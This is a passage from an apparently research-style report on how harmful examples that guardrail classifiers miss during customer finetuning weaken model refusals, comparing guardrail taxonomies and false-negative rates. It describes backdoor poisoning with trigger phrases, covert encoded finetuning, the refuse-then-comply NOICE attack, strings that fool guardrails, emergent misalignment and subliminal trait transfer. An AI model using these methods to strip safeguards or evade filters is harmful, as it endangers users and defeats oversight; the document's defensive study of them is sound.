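The number of harmless examples does not appear in the calculation, because adding harmless data adds batches without weakening the effect of each leaked example. Harmless data protects the model only if training on it makes refusals more likely again, and there is no obvious reason why database queries would do that. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it ignores that g shrinks as the model learns and that common optimisers rescale the updates.

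If the push toward harmful behavior grows roughly in proportion to the number of leaked examples, large customers are a bigger risk than their leaked share suggests. In the lock firm's upload of 10,000 conversations, the guardrail missed 18 harmful examples, or 0.19% of the kept data. In an upload of 100,000 conversations with the same harmful share, it would miss 180. That would still be 0.19% of the kept data, but the push would be ten times as large.

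*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) gives some support for this. When the researchers kept the harmful share constant and increased the number of customer examples from 1,000 to 2,500, the proportion of harmful responses after ordinary finetuning rose from 16.2% to 63.2%. The number of updates presumably rose too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the count, but it shows that the same harmful share can do very different amounts of damage.

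In other runs, Yang and colleagues varied the number of harmful pairs directly, adding 100 or 500 chosen at random from the 1,500 to each task. The table shows the harmful rate with 100 random pairs, the 392 missed pairs and 500 random pairs, in that order. The percentage after each task is the share of the training data that 100 pairs make up.

| Task | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
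|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL (0.13%) | 51.1 / 46.6 / 63.8 | 2.2 / 27.6 / 53.1 | 2.7 / 27.9 / 57.1 | 45.4 / 51.4 / 50.5 | 48.7 / 43.3 / 57.7 |
| CHEAT (0.33%) | 39.3 / 32.1 / 62.1 | 0.1 / 4.6 / 11.6 | 0.6 / 8.4 / 45.4 | 47.3 / 49.9 / 57.3 | 40.9 / 36.1 / 47.4 |
| NL2BASH (0.37%) | 42.0 / 37.4 / 61.7 | 6.0 / 10.6 / 56.3 | 2.4 / 23.4 / 62.3 | 44.6 / 50.0 / 54.9 | 43.1 / 42.0 / 51.7 |
| SAMSum (0.67%) | 10.4 / 25.7 / 48.1 | 1.3 / 4.1 / 6.6 | 1.1 / 7.1 / 21.7 | 30.0 / 41.3 / 51.6 | 24.0 / 33.6 / 50.0 |
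| TOXIC (1.93%) | 34.6 / 39.4 / 63.6 | 0.4 / 12.4 / 46.4 | 1.0 / 24.0 / 61.0 | 35.1 / 50.9 / 55.4 | 43.0 / 40.3 / 54.4 |

The share of harmful examples in the finetuning data clearly doesn't predict the damage. Gemma's harmful rate was 51.1% with 100 harmful pairs among 77,577 SQL examples, but 10.4% with 100 among 14,732 dialogue summaries, even though the harmful share was about five times as high in the summaries. Mistral and Qwen also had higher harmful rates with SQL than with the summaries.

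The number of harmful pairs alone doesn't explain the damage either, because both of those Gemma runs contained 100. Something about the task changes how much the model learns from them. The number of updates may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain all the differences. SQL had about 810 updates and the summaries about 155, while TOXIC had only about 54, yet Gemma's harmful rate on TOXIC was more than three times as high as on the summaries.

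Another possible explanation is response length. Training software often averages the loss over all response tokens in a batch. If a batch has 95 task examples with two-token labels and one harmful answer of 100 tokens, the harmful answer makes up about a third of the tokens, compared with about 4% if the task responses are 25-token summaries. This could give harmful pairs more effect in the two classification tasks, CHEAT and TOXIC, but it wouldn't obviously explain SQL. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation on these data.

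For a given task and model, more harmful pairs generally did more damage until the effect levelled off. Gemma's rate on SQL rose from 4.5% with no harmful pairs to 51.1% with 100 and 63.8% with 500, then stayed at about that level with 1,500. *DANGERLENS* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model with half a billion parameters. The model's attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 18.5% with 200 harmful examples and 27.0% with 400, and was 25.0% with 600. Where the effect has levelled off, a better guardrail could remove many harmful examples without making the model much safer.

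The two Llama models look more like they have a threshold. On all five tasks, 100 random pairs left both at or below 6.0%, while 500 pairs on SQL took them above 50%. In the 2023 experiment, 10 examples were enough to take Llama 2 7B to 50.0%, but the settings were very different. Qi and colleagues made five passes in batches of 10, so E·k/B was 5. Yang and colleagues made a single pass in batches of 96, so for 100 pairs it was about 1. The 2023 experiment also used a learning rate two and a half times as high and updated all the weights, whereas Yang and colleagues used a form of LoRA. Ten examples can be enough to remove a model's alignment, but ten leaked examples won't necessarily do so under a provider's own settings.

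### What research on backdoors adds

The largest experiments on whether the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data concern a different problem, backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

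They then finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the harmless data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service gave the same result. Both results agree with the calculation above, in which harmless data doesn't weaken the push from harmful examples.

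However, an ordinary leaked example has no trigger. Harmless training data never contains the trigger phrase, so it gives the model little reason to unlearn its response to that phrase. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues also added one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger, which taught the model to keep refusing unless it saw the trigger. An honest customer's file usually contains no such refusals.

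In a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests after training on 100 ordinary harmful examples. When the researchers added a trigger to the harmful examples and mixed in 100 refusals, the rate was 90.9% for requests with the trigger and 7.6% for requests without it. So a near-constant number of examples may install a backdoor, but we can't assume that the same number would cause a general loss of refusals. The differences between tasks in Yang and colleagues' table are another reason not to assume this.

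Souly and colleagues also found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained a high proportion of them. They suggest that the model may need a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If that also holds for ordinary harmful examples, a few missed examples spread through a large file could do more damage than the same number in one batch.

### Are missed examples typical harmful examples?

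The pairs GPT-4o missed probably did less damage than the same number of random pairs would have. Averaged over the table's 25 combinations, the harmful rate was 23.9% with 100 random pairs, 30.8% with the 392 misses and 50.1% with 500 random pairs. A straight line between the two random results gives about 43% for 392 random pairs, roughly 12 percentage points higher than the rate with the misses.

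The misses did less damage than 500 random pairs in 24 of the 25 combinations, the exception being Mistral on SQL. In seven combinations, three with Gemma and four with Qwen, they also did less damage than 100 random pairs, although there were almost four times as many misses. Gemma's rate on SQL was 46.6% with the misses and 51.1% with 100 random pairs, but on the dialogue summaries it was 25.7% with the misses and 10.4% with the random pairs. For both Llama models and Mistral, the misses did more damage than 100 random pairs on every task. The largest gaps were on SQL, where Llama 2 7B's rate was 27.6% with the misses and 2.2% with the random pairs.

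The missed examples may do less damage because they are milder, mostly borderline advice, rude jokes and answers with little practical detail. If a model would already answer a borderline question, training on the leaked answer produces a low loss and changes the model only slightly. This might also explain why the misses had relatively little effect on Gemma and Qwen, but it doesn't fit Mistral, which gave the most harmful answers before finetuning and still learned a lot from the misses.

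Alternatively, some of the misses may be mislabelled, and GPT-4o was right to call them safe. If those pairs had no effect, about three-quarters of the 392 would have to be mislabelled to leave only 100 correctly labelled, which seems like a lot. Mislabelling alone also doesn't easily explain why the effect of the misses varied so much between runs. The same 392 pairs went into every run, so they should have matched the effect of about the same number of random pairs each time. Crude straight-line estimates put that number at about 90 for Gemma on SQL, 260 for Gemma on the summaries and 300 for Llama 2 7B on SQL.

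Yang and colleagues describe GPT-4o as filtering harmful questions, but the BeaverTails labels apply to a question and its answer together. If GPT-4o mainly judged the question, many of the examples it missed could be harmless questions with harmful answers. Those examples would do less to teach the finetuned model to comply with harmful requests.

All of this is an inference from the table, since Yang and colleagues did not set out to compare missed and random pairs. They drew the random pairs from the full 1,500, so about a quarter of the random pairs were probably misses too. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise, such as 42.0% against 43.1% for Qwen on NL2BASH. Having several people relabel the 392 missed pairs would help to decide between the explanations, as would training on 392 pairs that GPT-4o caught. For now, mildness seems the more likely main cause, perhaps with some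 mislabelling.

Missed examples can do serious damage when someone has designed them to get past the guardrail. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* added the sentence "No, I won't do that" to the end of every PureBad response. Llama Guard-3-8B's false-negative rate rose only from 18% to 22%, but the AdvBench score of the model trained on the missed examples fell from 56.35 to 26.92. Four extra examples seem unlikely to explain the whole drop. The added sentence may have let through more damaging examples, or it may have changed what the model learned from each one. Chance could also have contributed, since this was a single run on a model with 1 billion parameters.

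### Damage that harmless data does by itself

Measuring the damage from missed examples requires subtracting the damage that the harmless task data would have done alone. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the average harmful rate rose by 27 points, and the harmless data accounted for only about 1 of them.

Other experiments found much more damage from harmless data. In the 2023 paper, finetuning for one pass over Alpaca raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. Dolly, another general instruction dataset, had slightly smaller effects. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

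The same kind of data can be harmless in one experiment and damaging in another. In the 2024 paper, finetuning Llama 2 7B on SAMSum raised its harmful rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, and finetuning it on a set of SQL queries raised the rate to 15.4%. Yang and colleagues finetuned the same model and measured 0.9% after SAMSum and 0.0% after SQL. The two groups used different test questions, judges and training settings, any of which could have contributed to the difference. The 2024 paper also found almost no damage from either task in Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. A provider therefore has to measure the effect of clean data on its own model, with its own settings, before it can tell how much harm its guardrail's misses add.

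The original safety training also affects how much safety a model loses when it is finetuned on harmless data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) aligned Llama 2 7B themselves, using 5,000 safety examples whose internal representations were either similar or dissimilar to those of the later finetuning data. After finetuning on Alpaca, the harmful rate was 44.67% with similar safety examples and 39.67% with dissimilar ones. The gap grew to 10.33 points when they also mixed safety examples into the finetuning data. They suggest that alignment learned from a narrow range of examples breaks more easily when the later training data resembles those examples.

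Similarity made no consistent difference when the finetuning data was PureBad. With 5,000 safety examples, the harmful rate was 67.00% for the similar set and 69.67% for the dissimilar one. Choosing better alignment data may therefore reduce the damage from finetuning on harmless data but do little about harmful examples that the guardrail misses.

The same study shows that harmless examples can do as much damage as harmful ones. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca's examples by similarity and took 100 from a group of questions that ask for lists. Finetuning on these raised the harmful rate of their most thoroughly aligned model from 3.33% to 69.67%, while finetuning on the 100 harmful examples in PureBad raised it to 64.00%. This may be because instructions for harmful tasks are often numbered lists too, so training the model to start with a list could make it less likely to start with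 a refusal.

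## Why do guardrails with different taxonomies and policies miss different examples?

Granite Guardian missed 3% of PureBad and Llama Guard missed 18%. In a footnote, *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* suggests that differences like this on open benchmarks might arise because developers train guardrails on different taxonomies and policies. A taxonomy lists the harm categories that a guardrail recognises, and a policy defines what counts as a violation in each category.

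The researchers did not test their suggestion, but other evidence supports it for some guardrails. One guardrail scored near the bottom on a benchmark in one test and at the top in another, where testers gave it the benchmark's own definitions. But policy differences don't explain every miss, and some damaging training data breaks no content policy.

### Five guardrails side by side

Meta built Llama Guard 3 on 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and added a category for abuse of code interpreters. The model's documentation, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, gives a rule for each of the 13. IBM's guardrail has six named harm categories and a general one, which *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) defines as content "considered universally harmful". For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used 13 subcategories to generate training data, but their guardrail answers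 only yes or no and doesn't name a category. Google's guardrail has six harm types, and *ShieldGemma* (2024) lists exceptions to several of them. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports separate results for 13 categories.

The table shows the closest category in each taxonomy for each of seven kinds of harm. The matches are approximate, and Granite Guardian's general category could apply to any row.

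| | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian | WildGuard | ShieldGemma | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and fraud | Non-violent crimes | Unethical behavior | Fraud and assisting illegal activities | None | Illicit |
| Swearing | None | Profanity | Toxic language / hate speech | Obscenity and profanity | None |
| Hate | Hate | Social bias | Social stereotypes and discrimination | Hate speech | Hate |
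| Sexual content | Sexual content | Sexual content | Sexual content | Sexually explicit information | Sexual |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Violence | Mental health and over-reliance crisis | Dangerous content | Self-harm |
| Copyright | Intellectual property | None | Copyright violations | None | None |
| Bad medical, legal or financial advice | Specialized advice | None | Material harm by misinformation | None | None |

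ShieldGemma leaves out theft, which the other guardrails include. In the lock firm's leaked conversation, an employee explains how to get into a neighbour's flat. Meta's rule on non-violent crimes covers theft and other property crimes, and IBM's definition of unethical behavior mentions theft. *OpenAI Moderation API*, an unofficial copy of OpenAI's documentation, gives "how to shoplift" as an example of illicit content. ShieldGemma's nearest category, dangerous content, covers harm to oneself or others, with weapons, terrorism and suicide as examples, so the lock conversation is safe on a strict reading of ShieldGemma's policy.

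All five taxonomies cover hate, but they define it differently. Rao and colleagues' training data includes a request for text implying that all Japanese people are workaholics. The reply admires the Japanese work ethic, and they label it harmful. IBM's definition of social bias would probably cover the reply too, because it includes attitudes that unfairly favour a group. Meta's rule covers only text that demeans or dehumanises people, which this reply doesn't obviously do, and Google explicitly allows positive references to a protected group. The lists of protected characteristics also differ, with age and veteran status only on Google's and serious disease only on Meta's.

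Guardrails also define sexual content differently. Meta's rule covers erotica, IBM's definition extends to discussions of sexual practices, and Google makes an exception for sex education. If a health charity uploaded its advice-line transcripts, one guardrail could filter out many of them and another almost none.

The policies also differ in which part of a conversation they cover. Meta words its rules in terms of responses, Google has separate rules for prompts and responses, and WildGuard classifies both. A provider that screened only prompts would discard harmful questions followed by refusals, even though training on them should help the model keep refusing. It would also keep harmless questions with harmful answers.

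A guardrail learns to apply its policy from labelled examples, so it may apply a rule poorly if few examples illustrate it. Google's team generated synthetic training data for only four of ShieldGemma's six harm types. They labelled the data for all six but reported results only for those four. ShieldGemma may therefore miss a lot of violence and profanity, the other two types, even though its policy forbids both.

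### When the policy permits the text, and when the classifier fails

A guardrail can miss a harmful example in two ways. In a policy miss, the guardrail's policy permits text that the benchmark counts as harmful, so the guardrail follows its own policy when it labels the text safe. In a classification miss, the policy forbids the text but the guardrail labels it safe anyway. Labelling the lock conversation safe would be a policy miss for ShieldGemma but a classification miss for Llama Guard 3, whose policy forbids it.

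Benchmarks usually count both as errors. For example, when Padhi and colleagues compared guardrails on several public datasets, they treated a text as harmful if it was labeled unsafe under the dataset's taxonomy, whatever the guardrail's policy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benchmark has 1,000 harmful texts, of which 700 involve violence, hate or sex and 300 involve theft or fraud. Guardrail A's policy forbids all of these texts. Guardrail B's policy has no category for theft or fraud, so it permits those 300. Each guardrail flags 90% of the texts that its own policy forbids and 5% of the texts that it permits.

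| Invented counts | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts its policy forbids | 1,000 | 700 |
| Classification misses | 100 | 70 |
| Harmful texts its policy permits | 0 | 300 |
| Policy misses | 0 | 285 |
| All misses | 100 | 355 |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 35.5% |

Let c be the share of the benchmark's harmful texts that the guardrail's policy forbids, m the share of those that it misses, and f the share of permitted texts that it flags. Then

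false-negative rate = c·m + (1−c)·(1−f)

Guardrail B's false-negative rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.355. This is about three and a half times guardrail A's rate, even though both apply their own policies equally well. Halving B's classification misses would only lower its rate to 32%, while adding a category for theft and fraud, and applying it as well as the others, would lower it to 10%. On a benchmark without theft or fraud, the two guardrails would have the same rate.

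The formula also shows that a guardrail can lower its false-negative rate by flagging texts that its own policy permits. If B flagged 30% of those texts, its rate would fall to 28%, but it would also flag many more harmless texts. Something like this could explain part of the gap on PureBad. On Padhi and colleagues' pooled benchmarks, Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, an earlier version of the guardrail in the PureBad experiment, caught more harmful texts than Llama Guard 3 8B, but a much larger share of its flags were wrong.

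A missed example probably does the most damage when the model would otherwise have refused the request, whatever kind of miss let it through. A policy that permits swearing matters little if the model already swears when asked. A provider should therefore compare a guardrail's policy with what its own model refuses, and worry less about whether the policy matches a public benchmark. This follows from how training works, but nobody seems to have tested it by varying only the guardrail's policy.

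### How to tell the two kinds of miss apart

The simplest check is to score each category separately. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on a benchmark they built from more than 150 published policies. They reported F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful texts that a guardrail flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are right) and is 1 for a perfect guardrail. On texts based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. All five taxonomies in the table cover hate and none has a category for impersonation, so policy misses probably explain much of the difference.

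Kang and colleagues also compared four generations of Llama Guard on the Instagram texts. From the first to the fourth, F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692 for misinformation and from 0.472 to 0.797 for cybersecurity. Over the same period, Meta replaced its original six categories with the longer MLCommons list, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). Meta also changed the underlying model and the training data, so the new categories may not explain all of the improvement. Nor can a missing category explain why F1 for hate speech fell slightly, from 0.777 in the third generation to 0.734 in the fourth.

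OpenAI's moderation service shows a similar jump. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a more accurate model that also detects additional kinds of harm. On Kang and colleagues' cybersecurity texts, OpenAI's text-only model flagged 0.4% of the unsafe examples and the newer one flagged 46.9%.

A low score in a category that the policy covers suggests a weakness in the classifier. OpenAI measured its newer model on its own 13 categories using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. A gap in the taxonomy can't explain the lower score, although rare categories also tend to score lower on this measure. Meta warns that some of its categories, including defamation and elections, may need up-to-date facts. For example, a guardrail with a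 clear rule against false statements about voting dates can still miss one if it lacks the correct date.

Scoring by category can overstate how much a guardrail misses, because one text can fit several categories. In Google's tests, GPT-4 flagged 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment. A guardrail that flagged those examples only as harassment would seem to miss hate speech, but filtering would still remove them.

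If the benchmark and the guardrail use different categories, someone has to map one set onto the other. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) did this for nine datasets, reducing their categories first to 19 and then to 15. For example, the researchers merged WildGuard's violence and physical harm with a BeaverTails category that also covers aiding and abetting. Carrying the old labels over directly introduced "mismatch and noise", so they had three models relabel the texts. They accepted a label only if all three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, and human annotators settled the rest. A quick mapping can therefore make a guardrail appear to miss examples when the mapping is at fault.

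A more direct test is to give the guardrail the benchmark's policy and see whether the misses disappear. Two groups have in effect done this with ShieldGemma-9B, which takes a definition of the harm in its prompt. Both tested it on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled in eight categories. Padhi and colleagues gave it only its "Dangerous Content" policy, and its F1 was 0.234. An F1 that low means it missed more than 80% of the harmful texts, unless its flags were less accurate than random guesses. Google's team gave it OpenAI's definition of each category in turn and used the highest of the resulting probabilities. Its F1 was 0.821, the highest of the models the team compared on those texts.

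The two results are not strictly comparable, because Google's team reported F1 at the best possible threshold and Padhi and colleagues did not. But the threshold is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Padhi and colleagues also measured how often a guardrail scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On these texts, ShieldGemma-9B got 0.721 and Llama Guard 3 8B got 0.922. Most of ShieldGemma's misses in that test were therefore probably policy misses. They came from the definition the testers chose, since ShieldGemma has other policies they could have used.

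Another approach is to disguise texts that the guardrail already flags. The policy clearly forbids these texts, so any new misses are classification misses. Kang and colleagues took examples that five leading guardrails all flagged and added strings designed to fool the guardrails. Some falsely claimed that the risk categories had changed. On average across the tested domains, the larger of two Granite Guardian models then labelled 92.8% of the examples safe, compared with 19.8% for WildGuard. The extra misses caused by the misleading endings on PureBad were also classification misses, because the harmful content and the policy stayed the same.

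### Guardrails that read a policy at run time

ShieldGemma's results suggest that writing the right policy into the prompt could fix policy misses. Granite Guardian's template also has a slot for a definition, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that developers can put custom categories into Llama Guard 2's prompt. When Padhi and colleagues set Granite Guardian's definition to jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards), it flagged every jailbreak prompt in ToxicChat, a set of real user queries. Recall doesn't measure how many harmless prompts it would flag with that definition, and Padhi and colleagues advise users to test any definition they write themselves.

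A guardrail given a new policy may still apply the old one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* points out that developers usually train and test a guardrail under a single fixed policy, even when they advertise it as configurable. Such a test can't show whether the guardrail is following the text in its prompt or the categories it learned in training. One can check by changing the policy and keeping the examples the same. If a provider deletes the rule against theft and the guardrail still flags the lock conversation as theft, it isn't following the policy in its prompt.

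Newer guardrails are trained to address this problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the academic model DynaGuard both judge text against a policy written by the developer. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for text and images with a built-in taxonomy of more than 80 specific risks. A user can apply all or part of it, tighten or loosen its rules, or add new ones. Its training data includes counterfactual labels, which give the correct verdict on an example under a changed policy. This should make it harder for the guardrail to succeed by memorising one set of categories.

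A provider that screens finetuning data would benefit mainly from using the same rules for the guardrail as for its own model's refusals. The lock firm's provider could add burglary to the policy in one sentence without retraining the guardrail, though a longer policy makes each check take more compute. This would only help with policy misses. A guardrail can still misjudge text when it has the right policy, and policy writers can't add a rule for a harm they haven't thought of.

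### What finetuning can do to the guardrail itself

A provider could also adapt a guardrail by finetuning it, but this can damage the guardrail much as it damages a chat model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (*When Safety Geometry Collapses*, 2026) finetuned Granite Guardian, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 for three passes over 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, the general instruction dataset from earlier sections. Before and after finetuning, they gave each guardrail 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that indicate a refusal.

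| Refusals of 20 harmful prompts | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 17 (85%) | 0 (0%) |
| WildGuard | 7 (35%) | 1 (5%) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 (5%) | 3 (15%) |

All 20 of Granite Guardian's outputs for the harmful requests counted as ambiguous, meaning they were neither refusals nor harmful answers. The distance between the model's average internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00 in the last layer the researchers examined. They suggest that a guardrail stores the distinction between harmful and harmless text in only a few directions of its activations, so a small amount of training can erase it.

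The result is a good reason to retest a guardrail after finetuning it, but it doesn't measure the increase in the false-negative rate, because the test looked for refusals and a guardrail outputs a verdict such as "unsafe". Llama Guard 3 refused only one prompt before finetuning, which is little evidence of how well it classifies text. Alpaca also teaches a model to answer general questions, whereas a provider adapting a guardrail would normally train it on texts labelled safe or unsafe. That might do less damage, or even improve the guardrail. The complete collapse of Granite Guardian's activations could also mean that this particular training run broke the model. Repeated runs would help to show whether it did.

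Hossain and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the damage. They identified the directions in a guardrail's activations that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. During finetuning, they added a loss penalty for moving the activations along those directions, and increased it when the new task and the safety objective would change the weights in conflicting ways. With this method, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the prompts after finetuning and WildGuard refused 20%. The method needs labelled harmful and harmless prompts that represent what the guardrail should catch, so a category missing from them may get little protection.

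### Harm that no category names

Some training data damages a model even though no taxonomy in the table would classify it as harmful. For example, the general instructions and mathematics problems described in earlier sections weakened refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study that found even larger safety and privacy risks from finetuning on step-by-step reasoning.

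Attackers can also design finetuning data that looks harmless, and Wang and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In covert malicious finetuning, the attacker encodes the harmful requests and answers so that each example looks innocuous to a moderator. In NOICE, the training requests are harmless, but each response first refuses and then complies, and the model learns to do the same with harmful requests. A better policy might catch the encoded text, for instance by forbidding anything the guardrail can't read. A content rule against NOICE would be hard to write, because no single example contains anything harmful and the damage comes from the pattern of refusing and then complying.

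Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on ordinary programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect was largely prevented when the requests in the training data openly asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The damage therefore depends on what the exchange implies about the assistant's intentions, which a guardrail that checks only the code can't detect.

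A taxonomy could include insecure code, but the usual categories don't cover it. Llama Guard 3 covers hacking and code interpreter abuse. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* (2025), which documents the next version, defines this abuse as including denial-of-service attacks and attempts to break out of a container. Neither category covers a login page with a careless flaw. Kang and colleagues' benchmark does have a section on code generation that includes insecure programming patterns. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged only 7.5% of the unsafe examples in that section, and the guardrail with the highest recall, NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive, flagged 56.1%. Those examples are statements, requests and conversations, so the figures may not apply to finished code with a flaw that isn't pointed out.

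Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect that is even harder to screen for, which they call subliminal learning. They had a model with a particular trait, such as a preference for owls, generate data with no apparent connection to it, such as lists of numbers. A second model finetuned on this data acquired the trait too. Misalignment could pass between models in the same way, and removing examples that mentioned the trait didn't prevent the transfer. The effect largely depended on the two models having the same base model, so a provider may learn more from asking which model generated a customer's data than from reading the data.

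A filter can also judge examples by their effect on the model instead of their content. Wu and colleagues, whose filter reduced the damage from Alpaca, find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to complying with requests. They measure how far each training example shifts the model in that direction and drop the examples with the highest scores. This can catch an example that breaks no rule, but only if the example does damage by making the model more compliant. Flawed code that gives a model hostile views, or a list of numbers that gives it a trait, might not shift the model in that direction at all.

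## How do false-negative rates compare on shared benchmarks, and how far can they be trusted?

False-negative rates differ a lot between guardrails tested on the same harmful data. In the two comparisons below, the weakest guardrail missed about six times as many examples as the strongest on one dataset and more than twice as many on the other. But a single guardrail's rate varies even more between datasets. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of one set of harmful prompts and 50% of another. A published rate can help a provider choose between guardrails for similar data, but it is a poor predictor of how many harmful examples a guardrail will miss in a customer's file.

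### Different guardrails on the same data

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tested five guardrails on PureBad and on the two versions with misleading endings. One ending claims that the response contains nothing harmful, and the other is the refusal "No, I won't do that". The table gives false-negative rates in percent.

| Guardrail | PureBad | With the claim | With the refusal |
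|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 15 | 13 | 37 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 18 | 19 | 22 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1-2B | 3 | 34 | 16 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1-8B | 3 | 22 | 13 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 3 | 14 | 12 |

If PureBad has 100 examples, a rate of 3% is three misses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. For 18 misses, it runs from about 11% to 27%. The test therefore separates the two families but can't rank the guardrails within either. The order also changes when the claim is added, even though the harmful content is the same. Llama Guard 3-1B then has the lowest rate and Granite Guardian 3.1-2B the highest.

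Yang and colleagues used a larger sample, the 1,500 harmful pairs from BeaverTails. They reported how many each guardrail caught, which gives these misses:

| Guardrail | Missed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 392 | 26% |
| WildGuard | 425 | 28% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 640 | 43% |
| ShieldGemma | 729 | 49% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 898 | 60% |

GPT-4o and WildGuard are only 33 pairs apart, and another sample might reverse their order. The other gaps are too large to be due to chance. Neither comparison included harmless text, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have come first in both.

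Other groups have tested two of these guardrails on BeaverTails. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured a false-negative rate of 39% for Llama Guard 2, close to the 43% above. *Legilimens* (2024) measured 81% for OpenAI's service, far higher than the 60% above. OpenAI replaced the model behind that service in 2024, so the two tests may have used different versions.

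The survey by Huang and colleagues gives a much lower rate, 7.71%, for a moderation model. The model is most likely BeaverDam-7B, a guardrail from the creators of BeaverTails, tested on BeaverTails itself. The survey's own experiments use the BeaverTails moderation model to judge answers, and *Legilimens* measured a similar rate, 8.1%, for BeaverDam on that dataset. BeaverDam was trained on BeaverTails' training examples, which resemble the test data and reflect the same annotators' habits. On three sets of harmful prompts from other sources, it missed 23%, 56% and 71%. Part of the increase may be because it was built to judge answers rather than prompts, but a provider that expected it to miss 8% on its customers' data could be badly wrong.

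### One guardrail on eleven test sets

Liu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 8B on seven sets of prompts and four sets of responses. Two of the prompt sets contain no harmless examples.

| Test set | Text judged | Harmful missed (%) | Harmless flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Prompts | 1.0 | – |
| HarmBench | Prompts | 2.1 | – |
| HarmBench | Responses | 3.7 | 35.3 |
| XSTest | Prompts | 18.0 | 2.8 |
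| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | 21.5 | 9.2 |
| WildGuardMix | Prompts | 34.9 | 4.4 |
| WildGuardMix | Responses | 35.6 | 3.5 |
| SafeRLHF | Responses | 35.8 | 17.7 |
| Aegis | Prompts | 43.3 | 2.4 |
| BeaverTails | Responses | 46.0 | 4.0 |
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 50.0 | 5.0 |

SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 hand-written harmful requests, and HarmBench's requests are similarly direct. ToxicChat consists of prompts that real people typed into a chatbot demo. The lock firm's logged conversations are probably more like ToxicChat, so the rates at the bottom of the table seem a better guide to them than those at the top.

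Newer versions of a guardrail don't always have lower false-negative rates. Llama Guard's rate on WildGuardMix prompts fell from 60.9% in the first version to 34.9% in the third. On BeaverTails, it fell from 46.2% in the first version to 39.1% in the second, then rose to 46.0% in the third, which also flagged fewer harmless responses.

### GuardBench and Poly-Guard

Bassani and Sanchez (2024) built GuardBench, an early large benchmark for guardrails, by combining existing safety datasets. Kang and colleagues point out that it inherits the weaknesses of those datasets and doesn't divide them into detailed domains. The guardrails tested on PureBad were among GuardBench's top performers, yet one missed six times as many examples as another. Good averages over many datasets can hide large differences on a particular dataset.

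Kang and colleagues' own benchmark, Poly-Guard, has more than 100,000 examples in eight domains. They extracted over 1,000 rules from published policies and had language models with weak or no safety training write texts that each break a particular rule. They also produced a harmless counterpart to each text that stays on the same topic but follows the rule. The test is hard because a guardrail can't succeed by reacting to the topic alone. The table shows false-negative rates in percent, calculated from the recall they report.

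| Guardrail | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 18 | 14 | 26 | 45 | 10 |
| WildGuard | 15 | 23 | 36 | 50 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 24 | 44 | 67 | 10 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45 | 39 | 34 | 71 | 24 |
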